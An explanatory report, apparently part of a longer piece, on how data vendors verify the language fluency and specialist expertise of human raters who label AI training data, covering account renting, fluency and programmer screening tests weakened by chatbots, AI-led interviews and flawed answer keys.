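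Bonuses may encourage account sharing even where pay is equal. According to Bot Mutiny, Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studied Outlier for two years, said raters had told him of bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked the full 24 hours without a break would have 7.2 minutes for each task. Three people taking eight-hour shifts on one account would find the target much easier.

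People also trade accounts on delivery and ride-hailing apps. Fortune (2025) reported on Facebook groups selling Uber and DoorDash accounts, one for as little as $65. A specialist in gig work told AlgorithmWatch that undocumented migrants sometimes borrow such accounts from friends without paying. The buyer of a Swahili safety label never sees the person who made it, so can't compare that person with a photograph as an Uber passenger can with a driver.

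### A tested skill and an untested worker

Suppose a Tanzanian doctor in Toronto passes a vendor's Swahili and medical tests, then rents out her account. The vendor's file still contains a real licence and two accurate test scores, but none of this describes the person now comparing the paracetamol answers. A better screening test wouldn't help, because it would only measure the doctor more precisely.

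Shared accounts can also produce a disproportionate amount of the data. If 10% of accounts are shared and each does twice as much work as an ordinary account, they supply 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%, of the ratings. An audit that samples accounts would understate how much of the data is affected, so an auditor should also sample completed tasks.

One person may also control several accounts. If that person rates the same comparison through three of them, the matching ratings reflect only one judgment. Even three different people on a team like Mugo's could give matching ratings because they had discussed the answer.

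None of this proves that a hired worker does bad work. The person using an account may be better qualified than its owner, although TELUS Digital writes of accounts passing to "unqualified contributors". A paediatrician in Nairobi, shut out because of her address, could rent a Canadian account and give excellent judgments in Swahili about children's doses. Such cases are plausible given Casilli's finding, reported by AFP, that data labellers earn little for their level of education. Victor claimed that accounts were suspended for poor work. If he was right, the accounts that remain would tend to be used by more capable people.

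A vendor that discovers a rented account therefore has reason to stop using it, but not to assume that every past rating was wrong. It could have a qualified person whose identity it has confirmed redo a random sample of the work, then check how often the answers differ. For some tasks, however, living in the right place is part of the qualification. For example, a highly skilled contractor in Nairobi may not know whether people in Madrid would hear a phrase as a joke or a threat.

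## How is fluency in a language tested?

"Fluent" covers several abilities, and a rater may have some of them without the others. A contractor in Nairobi could hold an advanced Spanish certificate and still miss a joke from Madrid. Someone who grew up in Leeds with Kenyan parents may follow a family argument in Swahili but struggle to read a medicine leaflet. A Tanzanian pharmacist will read the leaflet easily but may not understand Sheng, a Nairobi slang that mixes Swahili with English and other languages.

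Which of these abilities matters depends on the task. Comparing the two paracetamol answers requires careful reading. Labelling a teenager's message as a joke or a threat may require knowledge of Sheng. Red teaming also requires the ability to write convincingly.

Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters instead of the Devanagari script, and many Egyptians type Arabic in Latin letters, with numerals for some sounds. A rater who learned either language from textbooks may be unable to read these messages. Raters also have to notice register, meaning how formal or polite the wording is, because a phrase that is friendly between classmates can insult a grandmother.

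"Native speaker" is hardly clearer, because it describes which language someone learned first, which may not be the one they read best now. Researchers also use the term loosely. *Who Annotates in NLP* (2026), a large assessment of how papers on language technology describe their raters, counts raters as native if a paper calls them native or reports an ethnicity that matches the language. By that rule, raters described as ethnic Chinese would count as native speakers of Chinese even if they had grown up speaking English.

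### The European scale

In 2001 the Council of Europe published a more precise scale with six levels, the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages. At A1, the lowest, people can introduce themselves and ask simple questions. A2 covers routine exchanges, and B1 is enough for most situations on a trip. At B2 people can follow the main ideas of a complicated text. At C1 they can also understand long, demanding texts and recognise implied meaning. At C2 they understand practically everything they read or hear.

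The difference between B2 and C1 probably matters most for safety labels, since threats and insults often depend on implied meaning. *Who Annotates in NLP* groups raters described as "fluent", B2 or C1 together as non-native, so its categories would hide that difference.

The framework describes reading, listening, speaking and writing separately. A rater who reads at C1 but writes at B1 would be fine for comparing answers but poor for red teaming, and a vendor that records only "C1" loses this information. The levels also describe learners' general ability, so even C2 doesn't guarantee that someone knows the slang of a particular city. Because the framework only describes ability, somebody still has to write a test for each language and work out which scores correspond to which level.

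### Seven ways to check

| Method | What it measures | Can a language model do it for the candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What candidates believe about themselves, or want the vendor to believe | There is nothing to do except tick a box |
| Country of residence | Where the candidate, or at least the internet connection, is | No, but software that disguises location can |
| Certificate | Performance in an exam on one day | Hardly in a supervised hall, more easily in an exam taken at home |
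| Short vocabulary test | Recognition of written words | Yes, in seconds |
| Gap-filling test | Vocabulary and grammar in context | Yes |
| Writing sample | Writing ability, or access to a good translation program | Yes, in widely used languages |
| Live interview | Listening and speaking | Partly, by suggesting replies or translating speech as the candidate talks |

Self-report and location are the cheapest checks, and researchers have long combined them. Novikova, Lemon and Rieser (2016), in *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data*, wanted native speakers of English. They rejected an entry exam because workers could retake it until they passed, and because many workers avoid any job that has one. Instead, they stated the requirement in the task's name and accepted only workers with internet addresses in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. But impostors could see from the task's name what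 to claim, and millions of people in those countries are not native English speakers.

When no language test is available, researchers sometimes select workers by country instead. *Visual Affect Around the World* (2015) used language tests from the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower, but the platform had none for Persian, Polish or Dutch, so the researchers chose workers for those languages from countries where the language was official. For Dutch, a filter that included Belgium would admit people who speak only French. Workers in every language also had to judge at least seven of ten test items correctly. Many of the items were adjective-noun pairs that language experts had classified as correct or incorrect. Someone guessing between two options on each item would pass about 17% of the time.

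A more recent study, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), recruited 100 Chinese speakers through Prolific, using its first-language filter. Earlier work had reported many Chinese-speaking bots, so the researchers also asked each person to handwrite the first line of a famous Li Bai poem on paper. One submission looked AI-generated, and Google's SynthID, which detects a hidden mark in images made by Google's models, confirmed it. Passing this check is decent evidence that a participant isn't a simple bot, but weaker evidence of fluency, because the researchers supplied the line and a careful person can copy seven characters without understanding them.

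Certificates from established exams are stronger evidence because a vendor can usually confirm the result with the exam body instead of trusting an uploaded picture. But the organizations that run TOEFL and IELTS, two common English exams, treat scores as valid for two years, because people forget languages they don't use. Few people take an exam in their own first language, so requiring a certificate can exclude a native speaker, such as a Swahili-speaking doctor from Dar es Salaam, while admitting a diligent learner.

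The best-known short vocabulary test is LexTALE, which Kristin Lemhöfer and Mirjam Broersma published in 2012 for advanced learners of English. It takes about five minutes. Candidates see 40 real words and 20 invented ones and say whether each exists. If w is the number of real words they accept and n the number of invented words they reject, then

score = ½ × (100 × w/40 + 100 × n/20)

The score is the average of the percentage of real words and the percentage of invented words that a candidate identifies correctly. Someone who accepts every item as real therefore scores 50, and someone who gets 36 of the 40 real words and 15 of the 20 invented ones right scores 82.5. Among Dutch and Korean learners, Lemhöfer and Broersma found that the score predicted vocabulary well, correlated substantially with a general English test, and was usually a better guide than learners' self-ratings. An applicant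 for paid work has a reason to cheat that those volunteers lacked, and can paste all 60 items into a chatbot. Even a perfect score would be little evidence that the applicant can follow a warning about liver damage.

Gap-filling tests come closer to real reading. The tester removes words from a passage, for example every seventh, and the candidate restores them. In the Swahili sentence "Watoto ___ homa" ("The children ___ a fever"), the missing word is "wana". A beginner might write "ana", which is singular. Scores tend to track results on longer exams. But language models are trained to do something close to this task, so an unsupervised gap-filling test is now weak evidence of a candidate's fluency.

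### Writing samples and interviews

Before chatbots became common, writing samples worked fairly well. Yu, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Counting Datasets*, ran an experiment on MTurk in six languages. Among workers without a language qualification, 33% pasted in machine translation, compared with 7% of those with one. Filtering workers by a sample of their translation raised task accuracy from 63.5% to 81.0%, removing nearly half the errors.

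In 2022 a vendor could check for pasted machine translation by running the same text through popular translation programs and comparing the results. This check is less reliable against chatbots, which translate well and can word each translation differently. Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025), in *XToM*, had three people per language grade translations that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had made from English into Chinese, German, French and Japanese. The model's averages ranged from 94.1 to 99.9 out of 100, on a scale where the usual pass mark is 90. The texts were fairly simple stories and dialogues, and the graders were counting errors, not guessing whether a person had written the translations. Even so, an applicant who submitted work this good would probably pass a test that looked only for mistakes. Current models are considerably stronger than GPT-4o.

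A live interview makes it harder for an applicant to rely on outside help. The interviewer can interrupt, change the subject or ask what a proverb means, and an applicant who waits for a translation will pause in odd places. These pauses will become less useful for detecting translation as live translation gets faster. The result also depends on the interviewer, who may be lenient or mark down an unfamiliar accent. A vendor can reduce this problem by having a second person score a recording of the interview.

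Another weakness of interviews is that they mostly test speech, while raters mostly read. In a better interview for the Swahili project, the applicant would read both paracetamol answers on a shared screen and explain, in Swahili, what the mother should do according to each. This would test both reading and speaking, but not medical knowledge.

### Checking the vendor's raters with separately hired experts

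Meta has described its language checks in unusual detail. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) studied how close chatbot answers come to those of a native speaker in 47 language varieties, including Kenyan Swahili, Mexican Spanish and Hindi in Latin letters. They wrote question templates in English, which native speakers from the relevant regions translated and adapted. One question asks how to request a second helping politely at a friend's family gathering. Language models then produced two answers to each question, and raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities: fluency, tone, tone suited to local customs, and correctness about local matters. The dataset has 6,423 pairs of answers and 81,014 ratings.

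Whitehouse and colleagues used two groups of raters. An outside vendor supplied three raters per language. It verified their identity and location and, where possible, recruited them in places where the language is in common use. All of them had to pass the vendor's own fluency certification, wherever they lived. Three per language probably means that three people rated each item, because the paper also reports 450 raters for the fluency questions alone, far more than three for each of 47 languages.

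Meta separately hired one expert in each of 43 languages, but four varieties had none. Each expert had an initial screening and then a 30-minute language interview with a specialist. The experts received closer training than the vendor's raters, with two or three live question sessions a week, and supplied reference answers for a subset of the items. Meta compared the vendor's ratings with these answers and reported quality problems to the vendor.

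Both groups also took practice tests in each of the four qualities, and anyone who scored below 80% had to retrain. The practice examples were in English, so they could show whether a rater understood the scoring rules, and perhaps how well the rater read English, but not whether the rater knew Swahili. Before work began, the evidence that the vendor's Swahili raters were fluent was therefore the vendor's certificate and where the raters lived.

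Whitehouse and colleagues write that having two groups let them identify "discrepancies, severe errors, and blind spots". They don't say how many they found, in which languages, or how often the vendor's raters were at fault. Those figures would have been a rare public measure of how well a vendor's fluency certificate works. The design is still useful to other buyers because the certificate and the interview came from different organisations, so comparing the two groups could reveal a weakness in either check. A single interviewer, who also had to know the language, judged the expert's fluency.

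### Why high agreement doesn't prove fluency

Raters in the MENLO project agreed closely, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For several reasons, this agreement doesn't prove that they all knew their languages.

The project's first trial shows that fluent speakers can disagree. It covered Bengali, German, Hindi, Italian and Russian, which members of the team speak, and they struggled to agree with each other about local tone. They then improved the questions, guidelines and rating software. In the final dataset, the share of German ratings within one point of each other rose from 74% to 92%. Hindi rose by the same amount, while Italian fell from 79% to 71%. The raters had also changed, so the cause isn't certain, but clearer instructions are a more likely explanation for the German increase than raters who spoke better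 German.

The figures for individual languages also suggest that agreement between raters is a poor measure of their fluency. On the fluency questions, alpha was 0.84 for Kenyan Swahili and 0.73 for Australian English, which doesn't mean that the Kenyans knew Swahili better than the Australians knew English. Agreement depends partly on the material. Raters agree more easily when one answer is excellent and the next is barely readable, so a model that writes uneven Swahili and uniformly good English would produce this difference in alpha.

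Qwen3-4B, a small language model with no training on this dataset, also reached an alpha of 0.84 when Whitehouse and colleagues compared its scores with human ones, but it gave exactly the same score only 43% of the time. Alpha gives partial credit for near misses, so a rater can do well by roughly separating good answers from bad ones. People can also differ widely even when alpha is 0.84. Across the whole dataset, about one in five pairs of human ratings differed by at least two points on the five-point scale.

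Raters can also agree because they share a weakness. In Swahili, adjectives change with the noun, so "a good book" is "kitabu kizuri". If three raters with weak grammar all read "kitabu mzuri" and miss the error, they will give the same high score for fluency. Their agreement would hide the problem, but it could be found by checking their scores against Meta's reference answers.

The same caution applies to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of preference data from the chip maker NVIDIA. Of its 40,476 comparisons, 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. The company Translated recruited and managed the raters for these, and the entry requirement was "Language Fluency". Science raters, by contrast, needed a relevant degree, and code raters needed work experience as software engineers.

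Raters explained each choice in 10 to 50 words of English, so their explanations are direct evidence of their English but only indirect evidence of their Korean or Polish. Wang and colleagues didn't separate Simplified from Traditional Chinese when they chose questions, although a reader may be much more comfortable with one than the other.

Agreement on the multilingual items was 0.857, measured on a scale similar to Meta's. Wang and colleagues attribute the high figures across their dataset partly to strict recruitment. But they calculated these figures after keeping only the three closest ratings of each item and dropping items where even those three differed widely. This filtering would also raise agreement among raters who read the language poorly.

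The multilingual raters chose mild preferences, such as "slightly better", more often than the other raters did. Wang and colleagues suggest that Translated may have trained its raters differently from Scale AI, which supplied the rest, or that the questions were easier. Raters who weren't sure what they had read would also choose mild preferences, and the ratings alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

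### Translators compared with fluent non-translators

People who pass a high-level language test are not all equally good at finding mistakes. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of native Russian speakers who checked translations from English. The first group was 35 professional translators with verified English at C1 or C2. They had passed a test in which they corrected a machine translation, using the context and checking facts in the original, and had then passed an interview. The second group was 82 assessors, who had shown C1 English on a standard test but didn't need a degree or experience in translation. Both groups received the same training materials.

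Three translators separately marked the errors in each of 600 translations. Popov and colleagues used two sets of marks as the reference and measured how well the third matched them. They scored the assessors and several AI systems against the same reference. The assessors saw either two translations of a text together, as the translators did, or one at a time.

| | Translators | Assessors, two together | Assessors, one at a time | Best AI system |
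|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference errors found | 46.8% | 39.3% | 31.8% | 60.3% |
| Serious reference errors found | 65.3% | 55.7% | 49.8% | 82.0% |
| Marked errors that matched the reference | 44.3% | 47.1% | 46.4% | 45.8% |
| Combined score (F1) | 45.5 | 42.8 | 37.7 | 52.1 |
| Better of two translations chosen | 75.3% | 68.0% | 65.0% | 69.3% |

The combined score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), takes into account both the share of errors found (R, the first row) and the share of marks that match the reference (P, the third row). When both groups saw two translations together, the translators led by only 2.7 points. The gap was wider on serious errors, of which the translators found about 65% and the assessors about 56%. The assessors' marks were slightly more likely to match the reference, so their main weakness was missing errors, which is probably worse for safety work than marking false ones.

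Even this gap may not be due to skill alone. The reference came from the translators' own group, and people with the same background may notice the same things. Translators also spent a median of 14 minutes on each text, while assessors spent 5 and might have found more with the same time. The translators earned about twice as much per hour, so having them check a text cost roughly 5.6 times as much (2 × 14 ÷ 5). Showing assessors two translations at a time instead of one raised their score by 5.1 points, almost double the gap between the groups. A buyer could therefore improve results more cheaply by changing how the task is presented than by hiring translators.

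The study also showed that even professional translators, working in their first language, caught less than half of the errors that another professional had marked. Many of these errors were matters of style on which experts can reasonably differ. A language test can therefore exclude people who would miss nearly everything, but the group that passes still won't catch every problem.

As the last column of the table shows, the best AI system, which combined three commercial models, matched the reference better than the human translators did, though it was worse at choosing the better translation. An applicant taking an unsupervised error-finding test at home could get help of that quality, which would make the result less useful for screening.

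### Languages without a standard test

Vendors can't buy a fluency test for most languages. In *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* (2025), Carlos Catalan, a researcher at Samsung in the Philippines, points out that Japanese, Korean and English have recognised certificates but most languages have none. Catalan also describes another Samsung team that built translation systems for Spanish, Aragonese, Asturian and Aranese for a 2024 competition. None of the team's members spoke these languages, so they conceded that they couldn't verify whether the output was grammatical or kept the original meaning.

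A vendor could write its own fluency test, but it would need text that competent speakers had already checked. Yu and colleagues surveyed 156 datasets covering 222 languages and found that 68% of the languages had no hand-labelled data.

Catalan proposes accepting a degree as evidence of fluency for now, such as one in Filipino or African studies. A university can confirm a degree, and someone who spent three years reading Swahili literature probably reads Swahili well. But few speakers of any language have studied it at university, and some African studies courses require little knowledge of an African language. Catalan makes the proposal in a design for a recruitment website and hasn't tested how well degrees predict good ratings. School results might exclude fewer people. Kenyan and Tanzanian pupils take national exams in Swahili, so many doctors from these countries already have an official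 grade in it, although the grade may be twenty years old.

Some projects find a few people they trust. For *InstructLR*, Keita, Diarra and colleagues (2025) recruited five volunteers to check text in Zarma, which more than six million people in West Africa speak. All five were native speakers with experience of reading and writing the language. That experience matters because French is also in everyday use there, and a person can speak Zarma at home but read mostly French. The volunteers' agreement (alpha) on a sample of 351 items was 0.793. Keita and colleagues warn that so few people may not cover the language's dialects. They also say that the checks focused on grammar and fluency rather than facts, so a fluent answer with a dangerous dose could have passed.

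Their work suggests that writing samples were still somewhat useful for testing Zarma in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models they tried, had only a basic grasp of the language. An automatic check flagged 4,563 of its 50,000 drafts for urgent human review, and reviewers found awkward phrasing, misused suffixes and inconsistent tenses. An applicant who submitted such a draft would risk being caught. But the automatic check accepted 86% of the drafts without correction, so many short samples might have looked clean. Newer models may also write better Zarma. The vendor would still need a Zarma speaker to read the samples.

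Community vouching relies on the fact that speakers of a small language often know one another. A vendor might begin with a teacher, a radio presenter or a translator whose public work proves their ability, and ask that person to recommend others. An impostor would struggle to convince a neighbour that they speak Zarma, but the neighbour may lie for them as a favour or for a share of the pay, and a referral bonus would make this more tempting. A vendor could discourage such lies by suspending a person's right to recommend others after a bad recommendation. Chains of recommendations also tend to stay within one town or family, which would make the dialect problem worse.

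Applicants could also grade each other's writing without seeing names. Peer review is cheap, but it fails if most of the reviewers are unqualified. In the earlier example of a rare skill, 83% of applicants were impostors. If a vendor drew panels of three reviewers at random from that group, impostors would be the majority on about 92% of them. Impostors might approve each other's machine translations and reject a real speaker whose spelling looked unfamiliar. The first reviewers therefore have to be people whose ability the vendor has confirmed in some other way, and they can then approve further reviewers. Even two or three such people could be enough to start with, if they don't all come from the same town.

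## How is knowledge of a field tested?

A trusted Swahili speaker can confirm that an applicant reads the language well, but may not know how much paracetamol a small child can safely take. To find out whether the applicant knows, a vendor can check her credentials, such as degrees or licences, and test her knowledge with questions about medicine. It can also test her skill at the task itself, which is judging a model's answers under the buyer's rules.

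People often have a credential, knowledge of the field or skill at rating without having the others. A dermatologist who last treated a child twenty years ago has a valid medical licence but might need to look up a child's dose, while an experienced pharmacy assistant with no degree may know it by heart. A paediatrician may also know the dose and still be a poor rater. If the buyer's rules take a point off any answer about fever that doesn't explain when to see a doctor, a paediatrician who finds this fussy may ignore the rule and score answers by her own taste. A careful copy editor would apply the rule every time but miss an overdose recommended in the answer.

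Some fields have no credentials. No university awards a degree in teenage humour, for example, and many of the people who know it best are too young to sign a contract. 虎嗅网 mentions a job advertisement for an expert in the humour of North Americans in their early and middle teens. The expert had to be able to explain jokes clearly and logically.

### Checking a degree or licence

The safest way to check a credential is to ask the institution that granted it. Universities confirm degrees on request, and many medical regulators, including Britain's General Medical Council, publish searchable registers. But an impostor can find a real doctor in a public register and apply under that name with the correct registration number, and the details will match when the vendor searches the register. An identity check makes this harder. The vendor can also require a certificate of good standing sent directly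 by the regulator, as employers often do when they hire doctors from abroad.

A failed search doesn't prove that the applicant lied. She may have changed her name when she married, or she may have retired and let her licence lapse but kept her medical knowledge.

A genuine credential can also cover a much broader field than its holder knows. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from across theoretical physics, and they doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. One problem is about black strings, and another is about fluid flowing over a flat plate. A vendor that records only "PhD, physics" could easily send either one to the wrong person. NVIDIA's requirement that its science raters have a relevant degree allows the same mistake.

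### Screening questions for programmers

Some of the most careful tests of claimed expertise come from researchers who study software developers. In one early survey, Danilova and colleagues paid a professional recruitment service to find programmers. Of the 129 people it supplied, 96 failed a programming test, according to Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!*

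For *Do you really code?*, Danilova and colleagues looked for questions that programmers could answer quickly and other people couldn't. They tested 16 questions, which involved tasks such as recognising programming languages, understanding basic concepts, spotting errors and working out what a piece of code does. Participants included 17 computer science students and 33 professional programmers. The researchers then gave the best questions to 52 people on Clickworker who said they could program, 42% of whom fell short. In a final test, 47 non-programmers could use any source they liked and earned €2 for each right answer.

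Danilova and colleagues tested a set of questions for telling programmers from non-programmers, and recommended six of them. In one question from the set, candidates read a few lines of code that reverse the phrase "hello world" and choose what the code returns. Answering takes practice in following a loop but no knowledge of a particular programming language, and about 94% of genuine programmers got it right. Non-programmers did worse than programmers on the set as a whole. The people paid to cheat often seemed to use Google, which helps more with definitions than with unfamiliar code.

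The most reliable questions also took the longest to answer. A follow-up, *Testing Time Limits in Screener Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (2022), found that a countdown could make them quicker to answer without making them unreliable. *ChatGPT-Resistant Screening Instrument for Identifying Non-Programmers* (Serafini, Otto and colleagues, 2024) explains that when 24 non-programmers tried to cheat with a countdown running, they could not get the answers from Google in time.

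Such questions also exclude real programmers. Ryan and colleagues ran an unpaid survey of 1,048 developers and dropped 86 who failed at least one of four screening questions, two on code and two on attention. They later reread these people's written answers and estimated that up to 86% of them (about 74 people) were genuine. One had said they would contact other developers in a company chat room about a security flaw, an answer an outsider would be unlikely to invent. The code in the questions resembled C, which many developers who work in Python or SQL never use.

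Nobody in that survey earned anything by pretending to be a developer, so most of those who failed were probably real developers. In a paid pool full of impostors, most of those who failed would be impostors, but real experts would still fail at the same rate. A medical test that asks about Tylenol, an American brand of paracetamol, could similarly exclude a doctor in Dar es Salaam who prescribes the drug every day.

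### How chatbots defeated the questions

By 2024 ChatGPT could answer all six questions recommended in the time-limit study, even without seeing the answer options. Serafini and colleagues entered each question ten times into the then-current version, which ran on the GPT-3.5 model. They then estimated how long a cheat would need by adding the time to type the question at average speed, the time ChatGPT took to reply and five seconds to pick an answer. The total was 22.7 seconds for a question about Boolean values, which had a 30-second limit. A question about websites left the least time to spare, at 2.6 seconds.

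Serafini and colleagues then designed questions that were hard to type into a chatbot. The candidate sees a picture of a programming concept for 7 to 15 seconds before a question about it appears, then has 12 to 15 seconds to answer in one or two words. The researchers tried 28 questions, some based on code, on 121 people and told half of them to use ChatGPT. The people told to use ChatGPT struggled and changed their approach after a few questions. The recommended test takes less than three minutes and, by the researchers' figures, excludes 99.47% of non-programmers while keeping 94.83% of programmers.

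That protection lasted about two years. Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts*, report that ChatGPT can now get past still pictures, so they have switched to video and audio that reveal the key information step by step under strict time limits. Models are getting better at video and audio too, so this advantage may also be brief.

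The original written questions offer even less protection. Ryan and colleagues gave five language models the six questions that Danilova and colleagues had recommended. All five models answered five correctly, and three also answered the sixth. None of the models correctly predicted the output of a short Node.js program, but a candidate can paste the program into a free website that runs it.

Researchers have responded to chatbots in different ways. *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026) showed candidates code as images, partly because ChatGPT limits how many pictures a free user can submit, though candidates can avoid that limit by paying. *What Motivates Whom?* (2026), a survey of open-source developers, still used questions from the 2021 set, including one, on little-known programming languages, that Danilova and colleagues had not recommended. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* switched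 to tasks that required a written answer, although chatbots can write those too.

Harder tasks may test knowledge better. Ryan and colleagues describe a paid study in which Alami and colleagues asked applicants to write short programs and describe difficulties from their own work, and warned them that software would look for AI-written answers. Alami and colleagues judged 99.5% of the applicants valid, and the twelve they interviewed came across as experienced professionals. The interviews are better evidence of expertise than the 99.5% figure, since a good enough chatbot answer would also have counted as valid.

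Ryan and colleagues advise researchers to invite only developers they already know if they pay participants, and to offer no money if they survey strangers. A vendor has to pay its raters, so it can use only the first part of this advice, by recruiting through hospitals, universities and professional associations.

### A model that passes a research-level quiz

Even much harder questions may not separate experts from impostors who use AI. Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for the hardest problems they could devise in their own areas, with answers that nobody could guess or look up. Without AI, a world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem, and experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, answered 49 of the 50 correctly when it could search the web and run code, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.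 It answered 46 correctly without web access.

At that price, a candidate could buy answers to a 20-question quiz for less than $60, a little over an hour's pay at the median rate on AITraining.jobs. Most quizzes are far easier and would cost less. The candidate wouldn't need to understand the questions. As Chandra and colleagues point out, some of the people who recently used AI agents to solve open problems in mathematics had no formal expertise in the subject.

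A hard quiz may still catch people who use weaker models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download, solved only 54% of the problems. But a vendor can't assume that impostors will choose a weak model when a strong one costs so little.

Even when a rater's answers are right, it matters whether they come from the rater's own knowledge or from a chatbot, because a buyer who wants a model's opinion can get it directly for $3 instead of paying a physicist. Buyers want human judgment most where they don't trust the model, and a rater who relies on a similar model will tend to miss the same mistakes.

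Chandra and colleagues also stress that a well-defined calculation comes late in a physicist's work, after someone has decided which question is worth asking and turned it into something calculable. Raters face a similar problem. The doctor comparing the Swahili answers has to notice for herself that the dose is the thing to check. A quiz question about the dose would point her to it, so even a supervised quiz would not test whether she can notice it on her own.

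### Interviews led by an AI

Candidates can easily pass a written quiz with help, so a vendor may prefer to hear them talk. Mercor's 20-minute AI interview is meant to cover both their background and their reasoning. 虎嗅网 reports that in Katya's interview, a faceless male voice called "Melvin" asked specific questions about her résumé.

Answers to questions about a résumé are hard to look up in advance, and someone who falsely claims to have worked on a children's ward may struggle to explain how the night shifts ran. But candidates write their own résumés, so an impostor can invent a career and rehearse it. The retakes that Mercor allows would make rehearsing easier.

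Public figures linking Mercor's interview scores to the quality of people's later work are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from ordinary hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment company randomly assigned applicants to an AI or a human interviewer, and human recruiters made the hiring decision in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more offers and were 17% more likely to be in the job after a month. This is good evidence that an AI can draw out useful information in an interview. But talking pleasantly was a large part of those jobs, and staying for a month doesn't show that someone can judge medical advice correctly.

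Older research on human interviewers gives a rough idea of how well interviews and tests predict job performance. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combined many studies that compared candidates' results on selection methods with their later job performance. Interviews with fixed questions and scoring had an average correlation of 0.42 with performance, tests of job knowledge 0.40, and unstructured interviews 0.19. A correlation of 0.42 is useful, but it accounts for only about 18% (0.42²) of the variation in performance between workers. Most of this research also predates candidates' use of chatbots.

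A vendor could measure how well its own interview predicts raters' later work, because it has both the scores and the work. It would need to admit some low scorers, perhaps on small trial tasks marked by a trusted expert. Otherwise it could compare only people with good scores, and wouldn't learn whether the people it rejected would have done worse.

A candidate can also use a model during the interview. In 2025 the start-up Cluely was selling software that listens to a call and shows its user suggested answers, which the other party can't see. The vendor's AI interviewer would then be assessing another model's answers, read aloud by the candidate. A better-qualified friend could also take the interview in the candidate's place.

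An interviewer can make such help less useful by changing the facts halfway through an answer. After a candidate gives the paracetamol dose for a ten-kilogram child, the interviewer might add that the child has already had a cold remedy containing paracetamol. A doctor will ask how much and when, but a current model would probably ask too, so the interviewer has to watch for pauses and glances away, which are also common in honest people. A supervised test centre would be more reliable, though expensive for a project that needs only a few doctors spread over several countries.

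### Testing the task itself

None of these methods shows whether someone can apply a buyer's rules. The best public descriptions of tests for this ability come from the early years of chatbots. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, looking for about 75% agreement, and graded the replies from 1 to 7, looking for an average of 6. They relied only on candidates' own statements about which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise.

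Ouyang and colleagues later hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the test. Pairs of raters in this untested group agreed 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% in the tested group. This comparison gives no evidence that the test made raters more consistent, though it wasn't an experiment on screening, and agreement isn't the same as accuracy.

Meta used a longer process for its Llama 2 model, described in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Candidates first took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing. They then answered 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking and writing answers, where they had to match Meta's criteria at least 80% of the time. Another 31 questions asked them to grade and rank model answers, and they passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. Finally, they replied to at least 6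 of 18 prompts, and Meta's staff graded the replies by hand.

Both companies tested whether raters shared the researchers' judgment, which made sense when most of the work was comparing everyday answers. Neither test would have shown that someone knew medicine. A candidate today could also ask a chatbot to apply the guidelines.

More recent disclosures focus more on careers. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI test built from real work in 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) required experts to have at least four years of professional experience, and the average was 14. The experts also had to pass a video interview, a background check, and a quiz after training. These requirements cover all three things that a vendor might check, but the paper gives little detail about how hard the quiz was. Meta's MENLO project reported a pass mark of 80% on its practice tests, but it studied language,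 not specialist knowledge.

Vendors mostly advertise their experts' achievements. Surge AI's publicity mentions senior project leaders from McKinsey and musicians with platinum records, according to 虎嗅网. A platinum record shows high sales, which may have little to do with whether the musician can explain why one chatbot's advice on harmony is better than another's.

Some testing happens after hiring. At Mercor, managers threatened to remove people who didn't finish tasks quickly enough, and new recruits replaced those who couldn't keep up. This tests performance on the real task, but it mainly measures speed. A doctor who stops to check a dose would do worse by this standard than one who trusts a first impression or asks a chatbot.

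### When the expert's answer is wrong

A test of knowledge needs an answer key, and an expert usually has to write it. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions for AI models, shows how often such keys can be wrong. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organised it with Scale AI, one of the largest data vendors. Specialists from around the world submitted questions that leading models had failed to answer (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Reviewers with graduate degrees assessed the submissions, but they didn't have to verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

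In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using an AI system that searches the scientific literature together with review by human experts. About 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading when compared with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, which lasted for milliseconds, and chemists predict that in bulk it would be a solid and would not behave like a noble gas. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

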